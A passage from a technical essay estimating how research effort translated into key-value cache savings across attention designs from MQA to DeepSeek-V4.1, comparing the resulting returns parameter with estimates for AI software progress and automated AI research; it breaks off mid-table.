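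If 5% to 20% of the people on the V4.1 list worked on attention and the cache, that would be 23 to 93 people. The percentages are a guess, but even 23 people would be several times the size of the GQA team.

The author lists are better evidence of continuity. Native Sparse Attention has fifteen authors, and nine of them also appear on the V4.1 list, so DeepSeek did not have to start each design with a new team.

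### Compute for the deciding experiments

Shazeer trained eight translation models for about two hours each and six language models for about three hours each, on a cluster with 32 TPUv3 cores, or 16 chips. The training runs add up to about 34 hours, so the whole study took about 23 chip-days. In 2023, Ainslie and colleagues used about 600 chip-days on the same type of chip, 26 times as much, to convert T5-XXL with 5% of its original training.

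Later experiments ran on other chips, so a comparison requires counting arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter the model uses on that token. This rule leaves out the attention arithmetic, which matters for long texts. The table's figures for GQA and MLA come from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). The other rows apply the rule to the published model sizes and token counts.

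| Design | Year | What the compute paid for | Operations | Multiple of MQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQA | 2019 | 14 small test models | 1 × 10²⁰ | 1 |
| GQA | 2023 | Conversion of a finished model | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 19 |
| MLA | 2024 | Experiments in the DeepSeek-V2 paper | 1.6 × 10²³ | 1,600 |
| Native Sparse Attention | 2025 | Two test models with 27 billion parameters | 1 × 10²² | 100 |
| V3.2 | 2025 | Conversion of a finished model | 2.1 × 10²³ | 2,100 |
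| V4 | 2026 | Full training of two models for release | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 120,000 |
| V4.1 | 2026 | Full training of one model for release | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 43,000 |

The GQA figure is probably too low. It equals 600 chip-days at about 30% of the chips' top speed, so it seems to cover only one conversion. The paper also includes an MQA conversion, a longer run and tests on a smaller model. The V3.2 figure is also too low, perhaps by half, because it leaves out the arithmetic for attention. The model trained on texts of 128,000 tokens, and at that length attention takes about as much arithmetic as the parameters do.

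The last two rows are not comparable with the others. Shazeer's test models had no use beyond the study, whereas DeepSeek would have trained a new flagship model in 2026 with or without a new attention design. Only the smaller trials beforehand count as research on attention, and neither report gives their size. If they took 1% to 5% of the compute for the final models, DeepSeek used between 4 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations on them for each generation, which is between a quarter and four times Barnett's figure for MLA. The compute for attention trials may therefore have grown very little since 2024, after growing more than a thousandfold in the five years before.

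Research effort didn't grow steadily before then either. Native Sparse Attention came nine months after MLA and used about one sixteenth as much compute, yet it strongly influenced later designs. V3.2 needed 944 billion tokens of extra training to convert a model from full to sparse attention. V4.1 avoided this conversion by using sparse attention from its first training step.

### Barnett's study of 36 innovations

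Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked how much compute AI researchers need to develop better methods. The study covers 36 pre-training innovations in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3, including those inherited from the two models' predecessors. For each, Barnett estimated the total operations for all the models trained in the original paper. Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the chips.

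Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no training compute. Most of these are faster ways to do the same calculation, which researchers can check in a few steps without training a whole model. Among the rest, operations per innovation grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), while hardware speed grew by a factor of 2.14 a year.

Barnett's list includes GQA and MLA but not MQA, because neither Llama 3 nor DeepSeek-V3 uses MQA directly. With the MQA estimate from the table above, the growth from MQA to GQA was 19-fold in three and a half years, or 2.3-fold a year, close to Barnett's average. From GQA to MLA, it was about 80-fold in one year. That jump probably has more to do with who did the research than with how hard the idea was to find. DeepSeek tested MLA while developing a large commercial model, whereas Ainslie and colleagues write that limited compute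 kept them from training a GQA model from scratch for comparison.

Compute is a flawed measure of difficulty in general, because researchers who have more chips run larger experiments, even when smaller ones would have been enough. Barnett makes this point too, and finds that the innovations developed with the most hardware also used the most operations. About half of the innovations took no more compute than training GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Growth in the compute used per innovation therefore doesn't show that later innovations needed more of it.

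Some of the growth also reflects cheaper chips. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.3 a year. Dividing 2.53 by 1.3 shows that spending grew by a factor of about 1.9 a year. Spending is closer than compute to what Bloom and colleagues mean by research effort.

### More teams working on the problem

Barnett measures the compute per innovation, but total effort also depends on how many teams are searching, which reference lists can roughly indicate. In 2019, Shazeer cited three papers on making a model read fewer tokens, all from 2018. In early 2025, Yuan and colleagues cited nine methods for discarding or selecting cache entries in their introduction, eight from 2024 and one from 2023. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* compares its design with three others that save across layers, all from 2026.

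These numbers suggest that more teams started working on the problem after 2023, when long contexts became common. We can't calculate a growth rate from them, because authors prefer to cite recent work and compare their design with its closest competitors.

Better data exists for AI research as a whole. The blog post *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* looks for signs of a growing "burden of knowledge", meaning that researchers have to learn more before they can add anything new, and so work in larger teams. It covers 5,186 papers from twelve long-established journals and conferences, and 1,422 preprints with more than 15 citations. The numbers of authors and references per paper both increased between 1983 and 2023, and increased faster among the preprints. The cache papers follow the same pattern, from one author and six references for MQA to six authors and 28 references for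 GQA.

A reader objected in the comments that research culture could explain both trends, since graduate students now have to publish more and collaborating is one way to do that. The reader also suspected that the number of papers was growing faster than the number of researchers, which would suggest that ideas were getting easier to find. Charlie, who wrote the post, conceded that cultural explanations are possible and that the original wording was too strong. Part of the growth from one author to fifteen on the cache papers may therefore reflect changing habits.

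### From one deleted letter to custom software

The difference in engineering work is easier to see. Shazeer's paper gives the code for multi-head attention in about a dozen lines. A programmer can turn it into MQA by deleting the letter "h", which stands for the heads, wherever it appears in the description of a key or value. Ordinary software could run the result immediately.

Native Sparse Attention needed its own GPU programs. Standard attention programs load neighboring queries together, because under full attention they all read the same keys. With sparse attention, neighboring queries may select different blocks of keys, so Yuan and colleagues load the queries for one token at a time, across all heads in a group, since those heads share a selection. They also had to write a version for training, which runs the calculation backwards.

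DeepSeek-V4 made training harder in another way. V4 merges tokens in blocks, so when engineers split a very long text across several chips, a block can begin on one chip and end on the next. Each chip therefore sends its last few unmerged entries to the next chip, which completes the block. All the chips then exchange their merged entries, and another program puts these in order and moves the padding to the end.

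Running V4 required a new way to organize the cache. Most serving software divides the cache into pages of equal size and treats every layer alike. V4's layers differ in how many tokens they merge into each entry, and the entries in their sliding windows expire. Tokens at the end of the text also have to wait until there are enough to merge. DeepSeek split the cache into two stores. One gives each conversation a fixed amount of space for the window and the waiting tokens, and the other holds the merged entries. A block in the second store can cover 128 tokens, which is 32 entries in one kind of layer and one entry in the other.

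V4.1 created a new problem because its layers share a cache. In training, DeepSeek places successive layers on different groups of chips, called pipeline stages, and each stage normally needs only the output of the previous one. A layer in V4.1 may need cache entries, indexer keys or a selection from a layer on another stage. DeepSeek solved this in three steps:

1. It put copies of the indexer on every stage that uses it, with one stage responsible for updating the weights.
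2. It extended the messages between stages to carry the shared entries and selections.
3. It added a system that tracks which shared data is still in use and frees the memory afterwards.

None of this work existed in 2019, and it probably took more people than the attention formulas did. But DeepSeek can reuse much of it. It wrote many of its GPU programs for V4 in TileLang, a language designed for GPU programming, and reports that this let it try new variants of attention quickly. It has also published several of its program libraries, which saves other laboratories the effort of writing their own.

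Some of V4's complexity turned out to be unnecessary. V4.1 drops the layers that merge 128 tokens and the overlap between merged blocks, and it computes indexer keys directly from the main entries instead of through a separate merging step. Most of its layers run with only 11 GPU programs per token during decode. The work per design has grown a great deal since 2019, but it does not have to grow with every new design.

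### Failures, secrecy and duplicate work

All these measures miss part of the effort, but this distorts the growth rate only if the missing share has changed. If three quarters of all attempts failed in both 2019 and 2026, leaving out the failed attempts would make the effort look a quarter of its true size in both years, and the growth between them would stay the same.

Papers rarely report failed attempts, which is why Barnett calls the study's compute figures a lower bound on what researchers used. Yuan and colleagues do describe some of theirs. Before settling on their design, they looked at grouping similar keys into clusters, but the clustering took too much computation, produced groups of very different sizes and had to be repeated regularly. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model that had no learned selector and scored each block by the smallest and largest numbers in its keys.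 Even when training began with 1,000 steps of full attention, this model predicted text less well than their final design.

Failures can also take as much compute as successes. MiniMax trained its abandoned sliding-window models on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens, about as many as DeepSeek used for the V3.2 conversion. Shazeer's failed models with fewer or smaller heads took two or three hours each to train. Each failure now takes more compute, but it is not clear whether a larger share of attempts fail.

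Secrecy probably makes the growth in research effort look smaller than it was. Google published both MQA and GQA, but the main designs since 2024 come from Chinese companies that release their models. Barnett's study leaves out closed models. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have done similar work since 2024 without publishing it, more of the effort is missing from the published record in 2026 than in 2019.

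Duplicated work adds to research effort but not to savings. Several teams developed GQA independently, and DeepSeek and Moonshot published similar block-based designs in the same month. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot all ended up updating each attention head's weights separately when training with Muon. Duplication has probably increased as more teams have joined the field. The duplicated work still belongs in the total because λ already accounts for it.

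**Reuse** has the opposite effect, because a later team doesn't have to repeat the work behind an earlier idea. In V3.2 and V4, all heads read one shared entry per position, as in MQA. *DeepSeek-V3.2* explains that this sharing is necessary for computational efficiency. An idea that took 23 chip-days to test in 2019 became part of designs that took thousands of times as much compute. V4.1 also took its division into two halves from YOCO and most of its 4-bit format from NVIDIA. Only cumulative effort includes the earlier work on these ideas.

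### Three estimates

The estimates below assume that yearly effort has grown at a steady rate, so cumulative effort has grown at the same rate. They cover the period up to the release of V4.1 in September 2026.

| Estimate | Growth per year | Since November 2023 | Since November 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.5-fold | 3-fold (1.7 doublings) | 16-fold (4.0 doublings) |
| Middle | 2-fold | 7-fold (2.8 doublings) | 110-fold (6.8 doublings) |
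| High | 2.5-fold | 13-fold (3.7 doublings) | 520-fold (9.0 doublings) |

The low estimate starts from the growth in the number of authors, which was 1.7-fold a year, and lowers that rate because some of the growth may reflect changing habits in who gets listed as an author. It also assumes that the number of teams stayed the same, which is unlikely.

The middle estimate is slightly above the growth in authors and the 1.9-fold yearly growth in compute spending per innovation, to allow for the additional teams. It implies that half of all work on the cache took place in the last twelve months. That seems high but possible, since those months included V3.2, V4, V4.1, MiniMax's sparse attention and several designs from other labs.

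The high estimate uses Barnett's growth in operations without correcting for cheaper chips. It would be the same if spending per innovation grew 1.9-fold a year and the number of projects grew by 30% a year, which may well have happened since 2023.

The guess about DeepSeek's staff gives a similar range. GQA had six authors in May 2023, so reaching between 23 and 93 people in September 2026 would mean growth of 1.5- to 2.3-fold a year. This is only a rough check because it compares one paper with one company.

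The figures since 2023 are much more reliable than those since 2019, because they depend less on how much work came before MQA. If researchers had done twice as much work by November 2019 as steady growth implies, the middle estimate of growth since 2019 would fall from 110-fold to 57-fold, while the middle estimate since 2023 would fall only from 7.1-fold to 6.8-fold.

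## Did the return on research effort fall?

Since late 2023, the return on research into the key-value cache has been high, with no clear sign of falling. If we count only savings from attention design, efficiency doubled about twice for each doubling of cumulative research effort, so the returns parameter r is about 2 (plausible range 1.5 to 3.4). If we measure from MQA in 2019 instead, r is below 1 in most cases, because MQA had already saved so much.

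### The break-even point

r is below 1 when efficiency grows by a smaller factor than cumulative effort. DeepSeek's cache per token shrank 437-fold between November 2023 and September 2026, so r is below 1 over that period only if cumulative effort grew more than 437-fold. For the part of the saving that comes from attention design, the threshold is about 51-fold.

The high estimate of effort growth is only 13-fold. Suppose researchers had put 100 researcher-years into the cache by November 2023. To reach the lower threshold, they would have needed another 5,000 by September 2026, or about 1,800 people working full time. If the earlier total was only 20 researcher-years, about 350 people would be enough. That is less clearly implausible, so the conclusion depends somewhat on how much work was done before November 2023.

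### How far the answer moves

The table shows the doublings of efficiency per doubling of cumulative effort if effort grew 1.5-fold (low), 2-fold (middle) or 2.5-fold (high) a year.

| Starting point | Savings counted | Total saving | r, low | r, middle | r, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA-8, November 2023 | All | 437-fold | 5.3 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| GQA-8, November 2023 | Attention design | 51-fold | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
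| MQA, November 2019 | All | 55-fold | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| MQA, November 2019 | Attention design | 6.4-fold | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Multi-head, November 2019 | All | 3,498-fold | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Multi-head, November 2019 | Attention design | 410-fold | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The uncertainty about effort changes r by a factor of a little over 2, but the choice of starting point changes it more. The last four rows cover the same years and research, and differ only in whether MQA's 64-fold saving counts as a gain or as part of the starting point.

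Starting in 2023 avoids that problem but biases the estimate of r upward. Of the 5.7 doublings from attention design since then, three only brought the cache back down to the size it would have had with MQA. Without those three, the middle estimate of r would be 0.9 instead of 2.0. But 0.9 is too low, since the newer designs reached MQA's size without its known loss of quality.

### Before and after September 2025

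In DeepSeek's series, later doublings of research effort brought more doublings of efficiency than earlier ones, so the return did not fall. In the middle estimate, effort doubled once a year, so the return, r, equals the number of times the cache halved per year.

| Measure | r, November 2023 to September 2025 | r, September 2025 to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored bytes, all savings | 1.6 | 5.8 |
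| Stored bytes, attention design | 0.8 | 4.1 |
| Read traffic at 128,000 tokens | 3.0 | 5.0 |

Effort may have grown faster than usual in the second period, which included both V4 and V4.1. But cumulative effort would have had to grow 11-fold in twelve months to keep the return on stored bytes at 1.6.

For attention design, r was about 5.4 between V3.2 and V4-Flash and 2.4 in the latest step, between V4-Flash and V4.1-Flash. Two steps are too few to establish a decline, and 2.4 is still well above the figure for 2023 to 2025.

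### Does each method run out?

One possible explanation is that the savings available from each method of reducing memory run out quickly, but this is hard to see because researchers keep moving to new methods. If so, further savings within a method should shrink, while total savings keep growing as long as researchers find new methods.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways progress on one part of a system can stall. The part may have little room to improve. A GPU program already running at 50% of the possible speed, for example, can get at most twice as fast. Or the part may be one of several that add to the system's total resource use, so improving it further doesn't reduce what the others use.

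Multi-query attention (MQA) immediately reached the limit of sharing keys and values within a layer. With sparse attention in DeepSeek-V3.2, most of the remaining memory traffic comes from the indexer keys. Compression into a latent vector also stalled, since most later designs of that kind store about as much as multi-head latent attention (MLA).

Sharing across layers is an exception. It halved the cache in 2024 and cut it about tenfold in V4.1. Several other methods have stopped yielding further savings or yield them more slowly, but there is no sign yet that new methods take longer to find. MLA appeared in 2024, trainable sparse attention in 2025, and token merging and large-scale sharing across layers in 2026.

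### Did long contexts release a backlog?

Another explanation is that many savings were available for years, but nobody needed them until software agents began to work with hundreds of thousands of tokens. If so, a burst of large gains should follow the growth in context length, mostly from existing ideas, and progress should slow once developers have used those ideas up.

The burst of savings in 2026 is consistent with a backlog, and so is the fact that V4.1 builds on both YOCO and MQA. But V4 and V4.1 needed new training and serving software, so the gains weren't entirely easy. The backlog could consist of savings that were possible earlier but not worth that much engineering.

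### Could returns simply be steady?

If r had stayed at 3.1 and effort had doubled every year, DeepSeek's cache would have halved 3.1 times a year throughout. Over the four steps, it actually halved 2.3, 0.7, 6.5 and 4.7 times a year. Read traffic at 128,000 tokens halved 2.3, 4.0, 7.0 and 2.2 times a year. These rates vary a lot, but four steps are too few to rule out a constant r, because research results arrive irregularly and moving a single release by a few months would change the rates considerably.

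Steady returns are harder to reconcile with the earlier years, because MQA took very little work and then no major design stored less than MQA in the reference model until 2026. The backlog explanation fits best because it accounts for both the long gap and the burst. It is also compatible with methods running out one by one. Its main prediction, that the next savings will take more work, is still untested.

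### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows what can happen after a backlog is gone. Participants try to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 GPUs. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, classified the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

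The first 20 records mostly applied known techniques, and only one introduced a new idea, the Muon training method that several large models now use. A third of the later records were original. Over the whole period, ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas by a further factor of 3.0, and original ideas by a further factor of 1.6.

In a later analysis, METR (2026) estimated the labor that went into the records. Until about January 2025, each 1% improvement took about $200 worth of work. After that, once participants had caught up with published research, it took about $2,500, or 16 hours. The cost then stayed about the same while training time fell by another 57%, which implies that β, the measure of how much harder proportional gains become, was close to zero over that range.

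As with the cache, the result depends on the measure. After January 2025, cumulative labor rose from about $50,000 to $250,000, or 2.3 doublings, while speed doubled 1.2 times, for an average r of only 0.5. This is compatible with a steady price per 1%, because at a steady price each doubling of cumulative labor produces a larger speedup than the last. On these figures, r rose from about 0.2 to 1.0 during the period.

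The labor figures are very uncertain. METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records and had a language model estimate the hours for the other records from the code. The contributors said that good ideas were getting scarcer, but that their tools and intuition had improved enough to make up for it. Others who follow the contest have said that recent gains are smaller and take longer to code. METR doubts that the labor needed for a given gain would stay constant over a wider range.

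A pause in progress also doesn't necessarily mean that improvements have run out. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell to 2 minutes and 20 seconds.

If the cache designs of 2026 mostly came from a backlog of existing ideas, the research effort needed for the next halving could jump in the same way, and then either keep rising or level off. The speedrun is better evidence in one respect, because every record has to reach the same accuracy, which isn't required in the cache series.

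### A series made of successes

DeepSeek's series shows a high return on research partly because DeepSeek has been the most successful company at shrinking the cache. If the series ended with Mistral Large 4, using 16-bit numbers, the saving since 2023 would be 4.7-fold and the middle estimate of r would be 0.8. With V4.1-Flash as the endpoint, in the same format, the saving is 122-fold and the middle estimate of r is 2.4. The leading model is the right one for measuring what research has made possible, but it is a poor measure of what a typical company has achieved.

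The series also ends just after a success. In March 2026, a month before V4, the same calculation would have given a 3.6-fold saving from attention design since November 2023 and an r of 0.8, compared with an r of 2.0 six months later.

Failed attempts are another problem if they have become more common, because the cache record includes only ideas that worked. METR notes the same limitation in the speedrun records. If failures rose from half of all work to three quarters, total effort would have grown about 14-fold since 2023 instead of 7-fold, and r for attention design would be 1.5 instead of 2.0.

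Finally, the series assumes that the latest designs preserve quality. If sharing across layers harmed V4.1-Flash's quality too much, the series would end with V4-Flash, and r would still be 1.9. If token merging also harmed quality too much, MLA would remain the best design, and r would be about 0.6. The estimate of r therefore depends much more on V4 preserving quality than on V4.1 doing so.

### Estimates for other AI software

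Epoch AI's best data is on the chess engine Stockfish. The engine's developers measure how much each accepted change improves its play, and Epoch AI converts this into an equivalent increase in computing time. It measures effort by the number of tests run on proposed changes, including failed ones. The resulting estimate of r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be above 1.

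Epoch AI had only one average rate of progress each for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical solver, and it measured effort by the number of authors. The central estimates for all four were above 1, but none was precise enough to rule out a value below 1. The cache estimate has similar weaknesses.

In 2025, Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI estimated r for vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers to measure effort. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports their central values as 1.2 to 1.9. For language models, the 90% range is about 1.1 to 3.2.

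Ho and Whitfill also tried a second method, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power. They put the yearly growth of software efficiency at 1.1, of computing power at 1.3 and of staff at 0.85, all in natural logarithms, and gave computing power a weight of about two thirds:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Cunningham and colleagues use the same approach with rougher figures. They assume efficiency and research inputs both triple every year, so r is 1. As a check on the cache estimate, suppose effort on the cache also tripled every year, which is faster than even the high estimate of its growth. Attention design has improved about fourfold a year since late 2023, so r would be 1.3.

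These estimates depend heavily on the assumed rate of progress. In a 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI estimates that training efficiency improves around tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold a year, Cunningham and colleagues' r would be 2.1.

But the newsletter warns that some of this progress may come from larger training runs rather than new research. In one experiment, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. The savings from sparse attention similarly grow with context length. Context length matters less for stored bytes, since measuring the cache at 4,000 tokens, with the sliding windows included, would only lower r from 3.1 to 2.8.

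Researchers at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, have also estimated r for AI software as a whole. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compare the speed of software progress with the growth in the number of researchers and conclude that progress has probably been faster. Forethought's later work, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, puts r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. Much of this estimate is judgment. Forethought starts from a value of 1.4 for computer vision, raises it to about 4 because better software also makes models more capable, then lowers it to 1.2 because hardware would stay fixed and returns may diminish more steeply over time.

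| Source | Software | Measure of effort | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Stockfish | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Three fields of AI | Published papers | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | OpenAI's staff and computing power | 0.96 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | AI training | Staff and computing power | 1 |
| Forethought | AI software as a whole | Earlier estimates, adjusted | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) |
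| Cache since 2023 | Attention design | Authors, spending and number of teams | 2.0 (1.5 to 3.4) |

The cache estimate is at the high end, but its range overlaps with several of the others.

Ho and Whitfill argue that more analysis of such data will not settle the matter, and that experiments would help more. One problem is that language models use ideas from other fields, so a count of language papers misses part of the effort. Residual connections, for example, owe much to work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much each group improves the software, although they don't expect this to resolve every question. A laboratory could do the same for the cache by giving several teams the same model and quality target but different budgets, and recording all their effort, including failed attempts.

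### From one component to AI research as a whole

Data on the cache have one advantage over most other evidence about whether AI systems that do AI research would speed up progress. Chan and colleagues point out that existing estimates for AI research measure how efficiently companies train models, but the number of AI systems a company could use as researchers depends more directly on how efficiently it runs models. A smaller cache makes models more efficient to run, and the record since 2023 shows that at least one part of this efficiency can improve faster than research effort grows.

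That result does not carry over to the system as a whole. If the cache accounted for half the cost of running a model, a 437-fold cut in the cache would only halve the total cost. The 8.8 doublings for the cache would become one doubling for the system, and with the middle estimate of effort, r would drop from 3.1 to about 0.35. Further savings would then depend on reducing the other half of the cost.

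Making a model cheaper to run also doesn't help much with work it can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which the slower of two processes eventually limits the growth of research capacity. One is the fall in the cost of running AI, and the other is AI's takeover of tasks that only humans could do before. Savings in the cache contribute only to the fall in cost.

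Research also needs computing power for experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimate that if AI systems supplied more labor but computing power stayed fixed, the effective r would be about a third of its usual value. That would put all their estimates below 1. If research on the cache depends as much on experiments, the r for attention design would fall from 2.0 to about 0.7.

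## How much is left to save, and would it still matter?

If V4.1-Flash stored long-range entries in only one layer and used one bit for each number, its cache would be about 18 times smaller, at 50 bytes per token. Nobody has shown that a model could work well that way. Shorter entries or more merging could save more, but eventually the model could no longer recall details of the text. Further cuts are also worth less than earlier ones at current context lengths, because V4.1-Flash already spends little of its time fetching the cache.

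### Counting what remains

| Way of saving | V4.1-Flash today | Furthest possible | Remaining saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing across layers | 4 layers store entries | 1 layer | 4-fold |
| Fewer bits | 4.45 bits per number, with scale factors | 1 bit | 4.5-fold |
| Shorter entries | 640 numbers, including the indexer key | No fixed limit | Unknown |
| Merging tokens | 1 or 2 tokens per entry | No fixed limit | Unknown |

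The 4-fold figure for sharing assumes that the four layers store the same number of entries, but the one in the upper half of the model stores twice as many as each of the others. Keeping only that layer's entries would give a 2.5-fold saving. The lower layers couldn't read those entries, though, because the model computes them from the lower half's final output. A single store for the whole model would have to come from an early layer. When Zuhri and colleagues made all 12 layers of a small model share one set of keys and values, the model became practically unusable. V4.1's sliding windows might reduce the loss in quality, but DeepSeek has not published a test.

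One bit per number is just as optimistic. If each group of numbers keeps its scale factor, the saving falls from 4.5-fold to 3.1-fold. *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (Magarshak, 2026) describes a method called TurboQuant that needs about 3 bits per number with negligible loss of accuracy and comes close to the limit for compressing each vector separately. Going from 4.45 bits to 3 would give a 1.5-fold saving. Combined with the 2.5-fold saving from sharing, that makes 3.7-fold, or just under two more halvings, compared with the 8.8 halvings in DeepSeek's series since 2023.

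Shortening the main entries can shrink the cache at most 5.2-fold unless the indexer keys shrink too, because those keys take 68 of the 356 bytes per entry. All four stores could also merge four tokens into one entry, as half of V4's layers did, which would shrink the cache by another factor of 2.5. DeepSeek chose to merge less in V4.1 than in V4, which suggests that it valued the extra detail more than the memory it would have saved.

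### How little memory would be enough in theory?

A cache contains no information that isn't already in the text, because a model with fixed weights computes the same keys and values every time it reads the same tokens. Magarshak uses this to calculate a lower limit on the cache's size. A good language model predicts fluent English well enough that each token adds only 3.3 to 4.3 bits of new information on average, so the keys and values across all layers add no more than that. V4.1-Flash stores 7,120 bits per token, at least 1,650 times as much.

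Magarshak calculates a possible saving of 914,000-fold, but that figure starts from multi-head attention with 3-bit numbers. V4.1-Flash has already achieved a factor of about 550. The rest is mostly out of reach, because a cache of 4 bits per token would just be compressed text, which the model would have to process again.

Exact copying requires somewhat more memory. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model with a fixed-size memory cannot reliably repeat a random string containing more bits than its memory can hold. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each random token carries 15.6 bits, or about 2 bytes, so a million tokens would need about 2 megabytes. V4.1-Flash uses 933 megabytes.

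In practice, models have trouble long before they reach this limit. Jelassi and colleagues trained models with about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. Such a string contains only about 1,400 bits, far less than Mamba, the best fixed-memory model they tested, can hold in its memory. Mamba still needed 100 times as many training examples as a Transformer. When they trained both on strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on longer ones, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost immediately as the strings got longer, while the Transformer's declined gradually. Pretrained Mamba models predicted ordinary text better than Transformers of similar size but were much worse at looking up a number in a phone book included in the prompt, so good text prediction is poor evidence that a small memory preserves recall.

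Haris and Onak (2025), in *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers*, prove a limit for attention itself. Their argument imagines two people, Alice and Bob:

1. Alice has a table of random bits with n rows and d columns. She turns each row into the value of one token and gives every token a key that is nearly perpendicular to all the others.
2. She runs an attention program on these tokens and sends Bob nothing but the contents of its memory.
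3. Bob enters a long query that points in the direction of one token's key. The softmax puts almost all the weight on that token, so the output is close to its row, and Bob can read any bit in it.

Bob can recover any bit he chooses, so the memory must contain on the order of n × d bits. This bound also holds for approximate attention, provided the vectors aren't very short. It holds for sparse attention too, when each query attends to only a few tokens but these can be anywhere in the text.

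The result rules out a cache that grows more slowly than the text and still works for every possible text. It still allows one-bit numbers, which would take n × d bits. Real text is much more regular than Alice's table, and Haris and Onak conclude that compression has to exploit that regularity. A developer can also make n or d smaller by training a model that needs fewer or shorter vectors, as with MLA and token merging.

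How well a cache can be compressed also depends on what later queries need. If they all concern Anna's letter, the cache can drop nearly everything else, but in a phone book any line might matter. *The risk of KV cache compression* (Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proves that once attention is sharp enough to pick out single tokens, no method without information about future queries can guarantee a much smaller error than keeping entries at random. With that information, the error can be much lower. A model trained with merging can learn what later queries usually need, which may be why merging has worked better in V4 than discarding entries has in already trained models.

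### What extreme compression loses

Most experiments of 2026 compress the cache of a finished model. *A Simple Plug-in for Improving Eviction-Based KV Cache Compression* gives an especially clear example of how average scores can hide a loss of recall. *A Simple Plug-in for Improving Eviction-Based KV Cache Compression* (2026) includes results for a 0.6-billion-parameter model with a rule called KeyDiff, which decides which entries to discard:

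| Cache removed | Average of 16 tests | TriviaQA (general knowledge) | Passage retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 70.4 | 75.0 |
| 25% | 28.1 | 66.7 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 23.1 | 62.8 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 16.7 | 59.6 | 6.0 |

Removing a quarter of the cache halved the retrieval score but lowered the average by only 9%. The average would have fallen by 17% without one test of question classification, where the score happened to rise from 20 to 54.5.

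Larger models with better selection rules lose less. In *Predicting Future Utility* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with its full cache averages 49.3 on the same set of tests. With 90% of the cache removed, it scores 44 to 45 under the best rule and 37 to 40 under the others.

*Verify Before You Fetch* (Kumar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used longer contexts, of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, to compare its own method, VERKV, with two methods that discard cache entries, KVzip and Fast KVzip. VERKV keeps the full cache in host memory and a small sample of it on the GPU. It estimates the error from using only the sample and fetches more entries when that error is too large. The table shows the percentage of full-cache quality that each method retained, averaged over three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters.

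| Reduction in GPU cache | KVzip | Fast KVzip | VERKV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 46 | 49 | 96 |
| 16-fold | 17 | 25 | 88 |
| 32-fold | 5 | 10 | 86 |

VERKV fetched between 2% and 23% of the full cache for each new token. The models could therefore do most tasks with a small part of the cache, as long as the system chose that part after seeing the query. But like HiSparse, VERKV saves only GPU memory.

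Writing new cache entries works better than keeping a selection of the old ones. *Still* (O'Neill, Sandomirsky and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network that reads each layer's cache and produces a much shorter one, leaving the language model unchanged. On questions about 256,000 tokens of text, the model scored 55% with the full cache, 40.7% with a cache one hundredth the size, and 22% without the text. The compressed cache therefore kept 57% of the benefit of having the text.

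These ratios are much larger than the 4-fold and 4.5-fold limits for V4.1-Flash, but the experiments compressed much larger caches. Qwen3-4B, the main test model in *Still*, uses GQA and stores 147,456 bytes per token. After a 100-fold reduction it would need 1,475 bytes, more than V4.1-Flash's 890, although it is a far smaller model. The experiments therefore don't show that a cache already as small as V4.1-Flash's could be reduced another 100-fold.

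The number of entries read per token may also be close to a limit. *LOCKS* (Hwang, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on competition mathematics problems from 2026, using an idealized selector that ranks parts of the text by their exact attention weights. When the model could read only 64 tokens at each step, it solved none of these problems, though it solved 56% of an easier set. With 512 tokens, Hwang's practical selector matched full attention on the competition problems. V4.1-Flash already reads only 512 long-range entries per layer.

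### Why an equal cut buys less each time

Suppose the cache accounts for 80% of the cost of serving a model, and researchers shrink its cost sixfold three times in a row:

| | Cost of cache | Other costs | Total | Cache share | Fall in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80% | |
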